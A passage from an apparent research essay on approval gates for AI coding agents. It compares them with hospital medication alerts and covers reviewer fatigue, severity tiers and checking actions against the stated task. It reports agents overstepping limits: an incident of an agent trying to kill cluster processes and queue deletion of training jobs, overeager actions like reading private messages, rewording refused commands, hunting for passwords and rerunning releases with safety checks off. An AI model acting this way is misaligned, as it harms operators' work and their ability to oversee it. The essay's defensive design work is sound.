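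Fatigue explains only a small part of the failures, however. Even early in a session, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If they had done as well throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143 and approved about 874 instead of 910. That would have prevented about 4% of the failures, so fewer prompts alone would not have made these testers careful reviewers.

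The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. A developer whose own database was at risk might well read more closely. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were obvious. The results also don't include how often testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%.

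### Evidence from shorter sessions and from real work

Two smaller studies also found poor review before fatigue had much time to develop. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. Participants approved 55% of the violating requests with an ordinary prompt, and 32.5% when the screen also showed the exact action, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps. They approved 24.2% with another version, which joined the relevant steps into a statement of what the action would do, though the improvement over the plain log could be due to chance (an adjusted difference of 7.9 points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 worse). The number of requests was the same throughout, so the gain over the ordinary prompt came from what people could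 see. These participants did better than Anthropic's testers, but half of their requests were bad, a much higher proportion than real operators usually face.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) varied the number of requests directly. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overeager, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to decide on all 18. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven overeager ones, for participants to decide.

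The second group had fewer requests to read, and 70% of them deserved refusal, instead of 39%. Participants in this group also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds on average instead of 8. Yet they blocked 53.9% of the overeager actions, compared with 59.6% in the group that saw everything. Screening out harmless requests therefore saved effort but didn't improve decisions about the rest. Eighteen actions are probably too few to cause fatigue, so the study is weak evidence of what the same screening would achieve over a full day. Participants may also have welcomed some of the overeager actions. In the group that saw everything, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

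Developers who work on their own projects report similar habits. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve actions this way, compared with 67% of the rest, a gap that chance could explain. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do so (70%) than those who had not (43%), and this gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each person used agents. Warnings and training may therefore do little to improve approvals, though the survey relies on people's descriptions of their own behavior.

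In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners describe clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when short of time. A vendor could easily mistake repeated approvals of the same command for trust, and might then stop asking for approval.

The best long-term evidence comes from reviews of code rather than commands. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents. Over about seven months in 2025, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by humans fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation but acknowledge that the agents may have improved, in which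 case some of the extra approvals were deserved. They had no measure of code quality, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

### A simulation of limited capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modeled what happens when each request makes the reviewer less reliable. In the simulation, a gate gives each action a risk score and sends the action to a person if the score reaches a threshold. A dangerous action that the gate allows always gets through. One that goes to the reviewer gets through with probability 1 − *r*, where *r* is the reviewer's reliability:

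*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − *C*))

The load is the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until the load exceeds *C*. Each request beyond *C* lowers reliability, *r*, by two percentage points, down to a floor of 20%. With a capacity of 25 and a load of 40, the reviewer is 15 requests over capacity, so *r* = 1 − 0.02 × 15 = 0.70, and three in ten dangerous actions get through. Reliability reaches its floor at a load of 65, and from then on eight in ten get through.

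Turan applied the formula to 125 hand-labeled agent actions that were chosen to be hard to judge, 83 of which were dangerous. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to the reviewer. For each reviewer capacity, the table gives the share of actions sent to the reviewer that let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the gate sends everything |
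|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending everything was worse than sending about two thirds, because most of the later requests reached an exhausted reviewer. But the best number of requests was still well above the reviewer's capacity, at 80 requests for a capacity of 10. Going over capacity helped because an exhausted reviewer in this model still catches one dangerous action in five, whereas nobody catches one that the gate allows, and this gate was bad at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. With a more accurate gate, the best share would probably be lower.

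The result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed rather than fitted to human data. If the reviewer's reliability stayed constant, even at a low level, sending every action for review would let the least danger through, because each extra review could only catch more dangerous actions. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for the curve's downward slope, but not for its height. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%, while Anthropic's testers started at about 17%. The simulation helps explain why more requests can make a system less safe, but its percentages should not guide settings.

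### Setting a limit

There is little evidence from hospitals either on how many irrelevant alerts prescribers can tolerate, according to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, a survey study on medication alert design. An owner can still estimate a limit from the time that careful reading takes. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the version that led to the fewest bad approvals. At 33 seconds each, an operator who spends ten minutes a day on approvals can read about 18 requests.

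The same arithmetic can rule out a gate before anyone uses it. The two gates compared earlier had false positive rates of 5% and 0.5%. The first raised 509 flags, which would take 4.7 hours to read at this pace. The second raised about 59, which would take just over half an hour. If the work lasts a week, only the second gate is reasonable.

A limit like this gives operators time to review well but doesn't ensure that they do. To check, the owner can repeat Anthropic's method and occasionally replace the text of a prompt with a dangerous command that will not run. Distinguishing a catch rate of 17% from one of 5% takes about 100 planted commands early in sessions and another 100 late in them, which a team can supply but a single operator can't. If the catch rate starts high and then falls, the owner should set the limit near the point where it begins to fall. If it starts low, the limit makes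 little difference, and the owner should change what the request shows, send it to someone else, or have the gate block the action automatically.

Repeated requests are the obvious ones to cut first, since repeated alerts were clearly associated with lower acceptance in Ancker and colleagues' data and the junior doctors complained about them. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* suggests showing the same alert at most two or three times per visit. It found that clinicians who postponed an alert saved no time compared with those who completed it, partly because the alert came back. An agent can create the same nuisance by rewording a command the operator has refused and asking again. A gate could count these attempts as one request if it can recognize them as the same action.

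### What operators do when requests pile up

If the owner does not limit the requests, operators will often do it themselves, and much less selectively. In Claude Code, 49.5% of active command-line users have written a standing rule for shell commands, and nearly all of them chose a very broad one. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command, and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python. The second kind of rule is almost as permissive as the first, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

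A rule that allows all Python commands removes the approval requests for both a harmless test and a script that wipes a directory. Auto mode therefore ignores the broadest rules, so those commands still go to the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

People without a software background seem to behave differently, at least at first. Yan had a third group set a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They could allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases and gave blanket permission in only 10. But they then approved two thirds of the overeager actions that the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of overeager actions, a smaller share than either of the other groups.

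*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the action had run under automatic approval. Some users had chosen this setting, which they call "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. The reports can't establish how much the setting raises the risk, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without incident. In 31 reports, the approval prompt contained too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

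## Sorting actions by the harm they could do

An operator who has time to read about 18 requests a day needs a gate that selects them well, and the most direct way to select them is by the kind of action. The gate's owner decides in advance which actions run silently, which run and leave a record, which wait for the operator's answer and which the gate blocks. Hospitals have sorted medication alerts in a similar way for more than two decades. Their results suggest that sorting alerts into levels changes what prescribers do, but the most striking figures depend heavily on how the software worked and which problems each hospital put in each level.

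### Two hospitals with the same interaction rules

*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals over the year from February 2004. Both used the same service to detect drug interactions, but one sorted its alerts into levels by severity and the other showed them all the same way.

| | Sorted by severity | Not sorted |
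|---|---|---|
| Alerts studied | 31,876 | 39,474 |
| Most severe alerts accepted | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe alerts accepted | 29% | 10% |

The most severe alerts at the first hospital were hard stops, so their acceptance rate would have been 100% even if every alert had been wrong. *Presenting Drug Drug Interaction Alerts to Clinicians According to Severity Level* (Paterno, 2006) gives the same explanation for a 100% rate in 31 primary care practices that used the same kind of levels. Hard stops were also rare, making up 0.2% of alerts, or roughly 60 in the year, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009).

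The 34% acceptance rate is more informative. When the software let them, prescribers went ahead with two thirds of the combinations that the hospitals' own rules ranked as most dangerous. Edrees and colleagues found a higher override rate, 87.3%, for pairs that experts had designated as hard stops but that prescribers could override. A hard stop therefore prevents many orders that a dismissible warning would not. Whether patients benefit depends on whether the experts were right about each pair, which acceptance rates don't measure.

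The moderately severe alerts are better evidence for sorting itself, because prescribers at both hospitals could override them. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a slide presenting the results, attributes the higher acceptance at the sorted hospital to fewer interruptions. That is plausible, because every alert at the unsorted hospital required a response, and prescribers had to type a reason to override one. In the primary care practices, by contrast, 76.9% of the 16,603 alerts were at the lowest level, which does not interrupt.

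But the two hospitals also had different staff and patients, and the comparison includes no measurements from before the sorting began. Clinicians in the primary care practices, which used the same three levels, accepted 46% of moderately severe alerts. A different setting can apparently change the acceptance rate by 17 percentage points, nearly as much as the 19-point difference between the two hospitals.

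### Reminders, warnings and mandatory changes in Shanghai

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger system, which reviewed 2,559,342 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. Software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as irrational, meaning they broke a rule about dose, quantity, indication or something similar. The rule's level determined what the doctor had to do next. A flagged prescription counted as intercepted if it was never issued.

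| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or type a reason for keeping it | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

Overall, the hospital intercepted 33% of the flagged prescriptions. Even at the mandatory level, 106 prescriptions were issued that the system should have blocked, and Tang and colleagues do not explain how.

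The hospital intercepted only 3.06% of the 25,844 prescriptions with a typed reason, compared with 40.87% of those without one. This gap also follows partly from the design, since typing a reason was the official way to keep a prescription at the warning level. Still, it shows that the requirement rarely led doctors to reconsider once they had begun to type. An operator who has to justify an approval will probably find a justification just as easily.

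A pharmacist was supposed to check those reasons. If one was online, the software sent them the prescription and the reason, and the prescription went ahead if they approved it or did not answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists received only 1,384 prescriptions in the year. They ran out of time on 295, of which 221 went ahead. They objected to 220 of the 1,089 they did answer, about one in five. If the unanswered prescriptions were similar, pharmacists would have objected to about 45 of the 221.

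Thirty seconds is very short for such a decision. People took a median of 33 seconds with the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. If an action is approved when the time limit expires, a reviewer who is too busy to respond lets it through by default, so a gate that requires an operator's approval should leave the action waiting if no answer comes.

The interception rates don't show how much difference the levels made, because the hospital put different problems in different levels. It had moved prescriptions with a mismatched indication down to the reminder level, and it intercepted only 1.7% of them. It kept most dose and frequency problems at the warning level and intercepted 67.8%. Doctors might have ignored the indication flags at any level, perhaps because the recorded diagnosis was incomplete. Tang and colleagues' regression included the type of problem but not the review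 level, so it can't separate their effects either.

One nasal spray shows how much the mix of problems matters. The ordering software filled in a default of two sprays per nostril, which is the right dose for adults but double the dose for children aged 3 to 11. The checking software treated the same "2" as the total for both nostrils, so it did not flag the error. After pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, flags for the spray rose from a handful a month to 3,022 in May. The hospital intercepted 85% of these prescriptions, probably because doctors did not want to defend a dose that the software had chosen for them.

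That single error accounted for 37% of the hospital's interceptions that year. Most of the intercepted spray prescriptions must have been at the warning level, because the other two levels together had too few interceptions to account for them. If all the spray prescriptions were warnings, the interception rate for the remaining warnings was about 43%, compared with 54% for all warnings.

The two-hospital comparison is much better evidence on this point, although it is older and smaller, because it shows how prescribers responded to the same drug pairs with and without a hard stop. An owner who wants to know how a level affects an agent should make the same kind of comparison by moving one rule between levels and leaving the others unchanged.

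### How experts choose what belongs at each level

Someone has to decide which interactions are dangerous enough to interrupt a prescriber. Phansalkar, Desai and colleagues (2013), in *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, searched 20 years of literature for the criteria that people had used. They then discussed the results with 15 experts from academic hospitals, companies that sell interaction databases, organizations that maintain their own, and bodies involved in regulating medicines. The panel settled on five criteria:

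- the severity of the possible harm
- its probability, which depends on details such as dose, timing and route
- the clinical implications, including how much work it takes to manage the interaction
- the patient's characteristics, such as age and other diseases
- the strength of the evidence that the interaction is real

The panelists considered the probability of harm as important as its severity but harder to judge in advance, because a company that writes rules for thousands of hospitals knows nothing about the individual patient. One panelist argued that a drug interaction should rank as more severe when the prescriber has an easy alternative, because the prescriber then has less reason to accept any risk. This argument applies even more strongly to agents, which can often try another route within seconds.

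Phansalkar and colleagues found no agreement on how many levels there should be. The US Veterans Administration used two and the database company First DataBank used three. The databases overlapped little in which interactions they ranked as important, and experts within one hospital often disagreed. In the Boston practices, warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole was at level 2, and clinicians accepted 93 of the 208 alerts for the double-strength tablet. Warfarin with levofloxacin, another antibiotic, was at level 3 and never interrupted anyone. Another committee could easily have set the boundary between levels 2 and 3 elsewhere.

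It is easier to agree on the most and least harmful cases. According to InformationWeek's *Medication Alert Fatigue Is Curable*, Phansalkar's team used a hospital system's own database, commercial databases and published research to draw up a list of just 15 drug interactions that every hospital should check. At the less harmful end, Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Many EHR drug alerts need not be intrusive* describes a review of 4,077 drug pairs that had produced 158,794 alerts in six months. The researchers looked for pairs whose alerts were often overridden and could be shown without interrupting clinicians. Overrides are a reasonable way to find alerts that could be made less intrusive, but experts still have to judge each one.

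This work can be useful before it covers every rule. In Paterno's data, 15 drug pairs produced half of the level 2 alerts. A gate's owner can likewise begin with the few kinds of action that cause most of the requests, and add the rare actions that could do the most damage.

### A three-color check run by a language model

The systems above assign a level to each rule in advance. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool at the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health that uses a language model to set the level case by case. When a clinician finishes one part of a patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a color, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern and appears as a check mark. Yellow appears as a bell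 that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they don't have to change anything.

Penda set the boundaries between colors by writing definitions and examples into the model's instructions. In early tests the model returned red far too often because patients' histories were incomplete. Those red ratings were reasonable, but clinicians would have had to document visits very differently to avoid them, so Penda relaxed the standard. Missing vital signs stayed red because a clinician needs them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Because of a programming fault, closing one red window also triggered a new check of a section the clinician was still writing, which could produce another.

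The main study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only what clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes.

The red window had little effect at first, and clinicians could ignore it as easily as any other alert. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red result unresolved, and ran the same checks for clinicians without the tool but hid the results from them. Initially the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then made the software faster and more reliable, appointed peer coaches and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians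 with the tool and stayed near 40% among the others.

The physicians' ratings also show whether the colors corresponded to errors. The table gives the share of cases with an error, by the last color the model returned.

| Part of the visit | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
| Investigations | 29.4% | 32.5% | 30.7% |
| Diagnosis | 46.2% | 35.3% | 20.5% |
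| Treatment | 68.1% | 54.0% | 33.6% |

The colors ranked cases correctly for three of the four parts but were useless for the fourth, investigations. Even where they worked, many green cases contained errors. The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error (kappa was between 0.22 and 0.29), which makes the differences between colors less clear. GPT-4o is several generations old, and a current model would probably sort better.

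A later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. According to epocrates, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts judged more than 90% of 1,000 high-severity alerts safe and appropriate. Failures were so uncommon that the trial could have missed a modest benefit. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with a range from 0.4 percentage points fewer failures to 0.8 points more. Allowing for differences between clinicians would widen that range. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her find an infant's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. Such benefits can be real but too rare for a trial of this size to detect.

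### Three questions about an agent's action

The severity of an agent's action depends mainly on whether someone can undo it, whether its effects reach beyond the project, and whether it affects people who did not give the agent the task. Anthropic used the first two factors when it graded harm in real sessions on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scored 0, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

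An owner needs to ask all three questions because each one identifies actions that the others miss. Discarding a day's unsaved edits affects one person and one folder, but it cannot be undone. Posting an internal document on a public website deletes nothing, but the owner cannot recall copies that strangers make. Stopping a colleague's computation may be easy to reverse by restarting it, but the colleague loses the time. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors.

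If all three answers are reassuring, the action can run, with a record if it changes anything. If any answer is worrying or unknown, the gate should prompt the operator or block the action. Prompting makes sense when the operator has information that the gate lacks, such as which of two similarly named jobs is theirs, and blocking when the agent has a safer route or an informed operator would almost never agree.

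It also depends on how well the operator reviews. Let *p* be the share of such actions that are harmful, *H* the cost of the harm, *c* the cost of reading a request, *q* the share of harmful requests that the operator refuses, and *d* the cost of a detour when the gate blocks a harmless action. If the operator approves all the harmless requests, the average costs per action are:

- letting it run: *pH*
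- asking: *c* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H*
- blocking: (1 − *p*)*d*

Suppose 1% of actions would each cause $1,000 of damage, reading a request takes 50 cents' worth of the operator's time, and blocking a harmless action forces a detour that costs $2. Letting the actions run then costs an average of $10 each, and blocking them all costs $1.98 each. Asking costs 50 cents if the operator catches every harmful action. If the operator catches only 13.6%, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, asking costs $9.14, only slightly less than letting the actions run. The dollar amounts are invented, but for any action that is harmful enough, the ranking of the options changes in the same way with the share of harmful actions the operator catches. An owner who has not measured how well operators review should keep the most damaging actions out of the "ask" level.

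### How auto mode sorts actions

Claude Code's auto mode, for example, lets the agent edit project files without a check because, as Anthropic explains, the operator can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. That reasoning holds only for work already saved there. Auto mode now shows its classifier whether the project contains unsaved changes before the agent runs a command that could discard them.

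The classifier compares shell commands, web requests and the other actions that reach it with more than twenty default block rules in four groups:

- **Destroying or leaking data.** Examples are overwriting a project's shared history, deleting cloud storage in bulk and sending internal data outside.
- **Weakening security.** An agent might turn off logging, install a key that allows later access, or edit its own permissions.
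- **Crossing trust boundaries.** This covers running code from unknown sources, searching for usable passwords and sending data to a service the operator never named.
- **Avoiding review or affecting others.** Examples are changing the main version of the code directly, releasing software to live systems and altering jobs that the agent did not create.

Which actions fall into the third group depends on what counts as inside the trusted boundary. By default, auto mode treats only the repository the operator is working in, meaning the project's code and its history, as trusted. An operator can add the company's other repositories, storage and internal services. A short list of exceptions permits routine actions that a block rule would otherwise stop, such as installing software packages that the project already lists.

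An operator can lift most blocks with a clear enough instruction, but Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. An operator who wants such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Organizations can add other actions to this category, and the ban then holds even if one of their own users asks for the action. It is sensible to apply the strictest level to leaks because nobody can undo them and they are a common aim of prompt injection.

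The table applies the three questions to ten actions, several of which come from Anthropic's incident log. The levels are defaults for when an operator's instructions do not mention the action.

| Action | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for a function's name | Run silently | It changes nothing, and the results stay in the project. |
| Edit a source file whose current version is saved in version control | Run and record | The operator can restore the old version. |
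| Upload new work to the agent's own branch | Run and record | Colleagues can see it, but it leaves their work alone. |
| Discard all unsaved changes | Ask | Only one project is affected, but the loss is permanent. |
| Delete every branch on the server that matches a pattern | Ask | Some may hold colleagues' work, and the operator knows which are obsolete. |
| Cancel the job whose name is closest to the operator's description | Ask | It may belong to someone else, and the operator can identify the right one quickly. |
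| Release a new version to live systems | Ask | It affects every user, but it is often a legitimate part of the work. |
| Search configuration files for another password after a login fails | Block | The password may serve another purpose, and the agent can report the failure instead. |
| Repeat a failed release with the safety check switched off | Block | The check may have found a real problem, and the agent can investigate it. |
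| Publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site | Block without exception | Nobody can recall the copies. |

Auto mode is stricter than this table. By default, it also blocks the pattern deletion, the guessed job and the release instead of asking the operator about them. That is defensible given how poorly people reviewed dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, but the agent may spend time trying other approaches when one good question would have settled the matter.

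Some actions have no fixed level. Uploading code to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command leaks the code if the repository is public. The owner can assign a level to "upload to a public destination", but the gate can apply it only if it can determine where the upload is going.

### When too much rises to the top

Severity levels tend to drift upward. A committee that leaves a dangerous interaction at a low level may have to explain a patient's injury, but nobody has to answer for one more interruption. A gate's owner faces the same pressure after every incident. Disagreements over severity also raise levels, because choosing the higher level is the easiest way to settle them.

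At Erlangen, only about one in six alerts mattered for the patient, but the software had graded nearly all the alerts severe, so the grade didn't help anyone choose which to read. AI Consult had a milder form of this problem even after Penda adjusted it. At the start of the main study, about 45% of visits produced a red result on a first check. Many of those results were probably correct, given how many errors the physicians found, but a clinician who gets a red result in nearly every second visit can't treat each one as an emergency. In the Boston practices, by contrast, hard stops made up 0.4% of alerts.

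Changing every "ask" to "block" is no solution, because needless blocks slow an agent down. In medicine they can delay urgent treatment, as the nearly hard stop on the warfarin pair did. The hospital in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) did the opposite and switched off the whole middle level of its drug interaction alerts.

A fixed limit on requests is a simple defense against drift. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and the operator can read 18 requests, the "ask" level can hold 1.8% of actions. Once it is full, the owner can add a new kind of action only by moving another kind down or into the "block" level. The owner then has to compare two risks, which is easier than judging whether a single action is dangerous enough to ask about.

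### When nobody reads the bottom level

Clinicians rarely respond to notices that don't require a response. The hospital in Shanghai intercepted 0.99% of the prescriptions it flagged with a reminder. Patient Safety Solutions compares such notices to advertisements on web pages, and cites a 2009 study in which the notices failed to get doctors to order recommended laboratory tests. Paterno did not measure whether the level 3 notices in the Boston practices had any effect. One of the most common was for a cholesterol drug combined with an antifungal shampoo, and it probably didn't encourage clinicians to read the others.

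An unread notice does no harm if the problem is minor, but a committee might downgrade a serious problem to a notice to reduce interruptions and then regard it as covered. In Shanghai, 42% of all flags were reminders. At Penda, the physicians found a treatment error in 54% of the cases that ended on yellow, the color clinicians were free to ignore.

The "run and record" level for an agent should therefore contain only actions that would be acceptable if nobody ever read the record. The record can still be useful for tracing faults or sampling actions for review, provided it includes what someone would need to reverse the action. For example, a gate can save a copy of each file before the agent overwrites it, so the operator can restore the file even if they first open the log a week later.

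## Comparing an action with the stated task

Sorting actions by harm helps determine how carefully a gate should check each one, but not whether an action is right for the task. The same deletion may be exactly what one operator asked for and a serious mistake for another. To distinguish these cases, a gate has to compare the action with the operator's instructions. Medication software seldom compares an order with its purpose, but a few hospitals have tried it, and their results help show when the comparison is informative.

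### Alerts for a drug without a matching diagnosis

Galanter, Bryson and colleagues (2014), in *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors*, studied an alert system at the University of Illinois hospital and its clinics. When a prescriber ordered one of the selected drugs, the software checked for a matching condition on the patient's problem list, a coded record of current diagnoses. If it found none, it showed an alert suggesting one or more diagnoses. For example, an order for metformin, a diabetes drug, would trigger the alert if the list did not include diabetes. The prescriber could add a diagnosis to the list, click OK to ignore the alert, or cancel the order.

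The hospital had introduced these alerts to make its problem lists more complete. Galanter and colleagues wanted to know whether they also stopped prescribers who had picked the wrong drug because two names looked or sounded alike. Since the logs did not record why anyone abandoned an order, the researchers identified these errors in four steps:

1. A prescriber started an order, received the alert and did not complete the order.
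2. The same prescriber ordered a different drug for the same patient within five minutes.
3. The two drug names scored at least 0.40 on standard measures of similarity in spelling and sound.
4. Two clinicians read the chart separately, and neither found a plausible reason for the first drug.

Between April 2006 and February 2012, prescribers received 127,458 alerts and abandoned 2,410 of the orders. A program applied the first three steps, which left 731 cases. The chart review confirmed 176 of them as intercepted errors, or 1.4 per 1,000 alerts. In 100 of the 176, the prescriber had picked fluticasone but wanted its nasal spray version. Without the fluticasone orders, the rate falls to about 0.6 per 1,000.

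The true number of errors the alerts prevented could be higher or lower. The software showed no alert if the patient's problem list contained a condition that the wrong drug treats, and some prescribers probably clicked through the alert without noticing their mistake. But the study had no comparison group, and some prescribers would have caught the mistake without an alert. A yield of 1.4 per 1,000 would be hard to justify for an alert with no other purpose, but these alerts also filled gaps in the problem lists.

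### Why drugs with few uses give better alerts

The share of alerts that caught a wrong-drug order varied enormously by drug. For nitroprusside, a hospital drug for dangerously high blood pressure, 6 of 19 alerts (32%) caught an order that should have been for nitroglycerin. For metoprolol, a very common drug for high blood pressure and heart disease, only 16 of 9,936 alerts (0.16%) caught an order that should have been for metoclopramide, which treats nausea.

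Galanter and colleagues had found in earlier work that indication alerts perform well for drugs with few legitimate uses and poorly for drugs with many. If a drug has only one use and the patient's record doesn't mention it, either the order or the record is probably wrong. If a drug has many uses, the software may flag a sound order because it doesn't recognize the use, or miss a wrong order because the patient has a condition that would justify it. Metoprolol, for example, treats high blood pressure, which is so common that the software would miss a large share of mistaken metoprolol orders.

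The nitroprusside figure is uncertain because it is based on only 19 alerts in almost six years, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 57%. Another drug in the study had an error rate of 100%, based on a single alert. Rarity may also explain part of the contrast, since prescribers seldom want nitroprusside and even occasional slips by those who want nitroglycerin make up a large share of the orders for it.

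A mismatch can also mean the record is incomplete. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines MedGuard, which flags a drug if nothing in the patient's chart explains it. Earlier research had found that missing diagnoses caused most of MedGuard's flags, so the new version suggested a diagnosis with each alert. At a Taiwanese hospital in 2023, MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,558 outpatient prescriptions, and doctors accepted a suggestion for 56.55% of the flagged prescriptions. Accepting usually meant adding the diagnosis to the chart, so this rate mostly measures corrections to the record. Doctors accepted 63% of the suggestions for amlodipine, which mainly treats high blood pressure, but only 12% for dexamethasone, a steroid with dozens of uses.

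Many mismatches are legitimate even when the record is complete. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* examined 1.6 million US prescriptions and found that 25% were for uses outside the drug's label, even with labeled uses defined broadly. Off-label prescribing may be one reason doctors in Shanghai changed so few of the prescriptions flagged for a mismatched indication.

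Prescribers who are required to state a purpose do not always state the true one. *Indication documentation and indication-based prescribing within electronic prescribing systems*, a systematic review, describes a study in which the recorded indication became less accurate with each additional option. Some prescribers typed nonsense into the free-text box to get past an approval system for antibiotics.

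### Starting from the purpose, or from what is usual

An indication alert prompts the prescriber about a drug's purpose after they have chosen the drug. Garabedian, Wright and colleagues tested the opposite order in *Comparison of a Prototype for Indications-Based Prescribing With 2 Commercial Prescribing Systems* (2019). In their prototype, the prescriber first selects the condition. The software then lists suggested drugs in green, alternatives in yellow and unsuitable drugs in red, and fills in the usual dose.

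Thirty-two clinicians each worked through four invented cases with the prototype and four with the commercial system they normally used. Reviewers who did not know which system each order came from found errors in 7 of 128 orders from the prototype (5.5%) and 38 of 128 from the commercial systems (29.7%). Clinicians were also faster with the prototype, taking 1.8 minutes per case compared with about 3.

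The comparison is biased in the prototype's favor because its designers had tailored the suggested drugs to the test patients. The errors included wrong doses and missing parts of multidrug treatments, which a well-chosen default prevents. Confusions between similar drug names, the kind that Galanter and colleagues counted, were too rare to compare, with one in the prototype and three in the commercial systems.

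The more useful result for agents is that clinicians stated a prescription's purpose more often when they had to start with it. Clinicians in the study were told to include the indication on the prescription. In the commercial systems, where this was an extra step, they did so about 61% of the time. In the prototype, every order included the indication, except in one case where privacy was a concern, because ordering started with it. An operator also starts by stating a purpose, so a gate has this information without an extra step.

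Some software, such as MedAware, uses machine learning to find orders that are unusual for similar patients, without needing a stated purpose. AHRQ PSNet summarizes a study in which chart reviewers judged 92% of MedAware's alerts accurate and 79.7% clinically valid. The hospital's existing software would not have raised 68.2% of them. These figures are much better than those from Erlangen, where about one alert in six mattered for the patient, although reviewers in the two studies applied different standards. The MedAware figures cover only the orders it flagged, so they don't show how many errors it missed.

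A gate could similarly learn which commands usually go with which kind of task, and flag a database deletion during a spelling correction. But operators sometimes want unusual things, and if agents often overreach in the same way, a system trained on their past behavior will treat that overreach as normal. An unusual action is a good reason to look more closely at the operator's instructions, but it isn't enough to settle whether the action is wrong.

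### Narrow tasks and vague ones

As with the indication for a medication order, an action that doesn't fit the task is probably a mistake if only a few actions would fit. If almost any action would fit, a mismatch is rare and provides little information.

The same gate can be useful for a specific task and nearly useless for a vague one, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose that 1% of an agent's consequential actions go beyond what the operator wanted. If the operator asked it to rename a function throughout a project, the gate might flag 80% of the unwanted actions and 1% of the others as mismatches. About 45% of its flags would then be correct. If the operator asked the agent to "get the site working again", restarting a server, restoring a backup and changing a password could all be part of the task. The gate might then flag only 10% of the unwanted actions and 5% of the others,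 and about 2% of its flags would be correct.

### Related, needed and authorized

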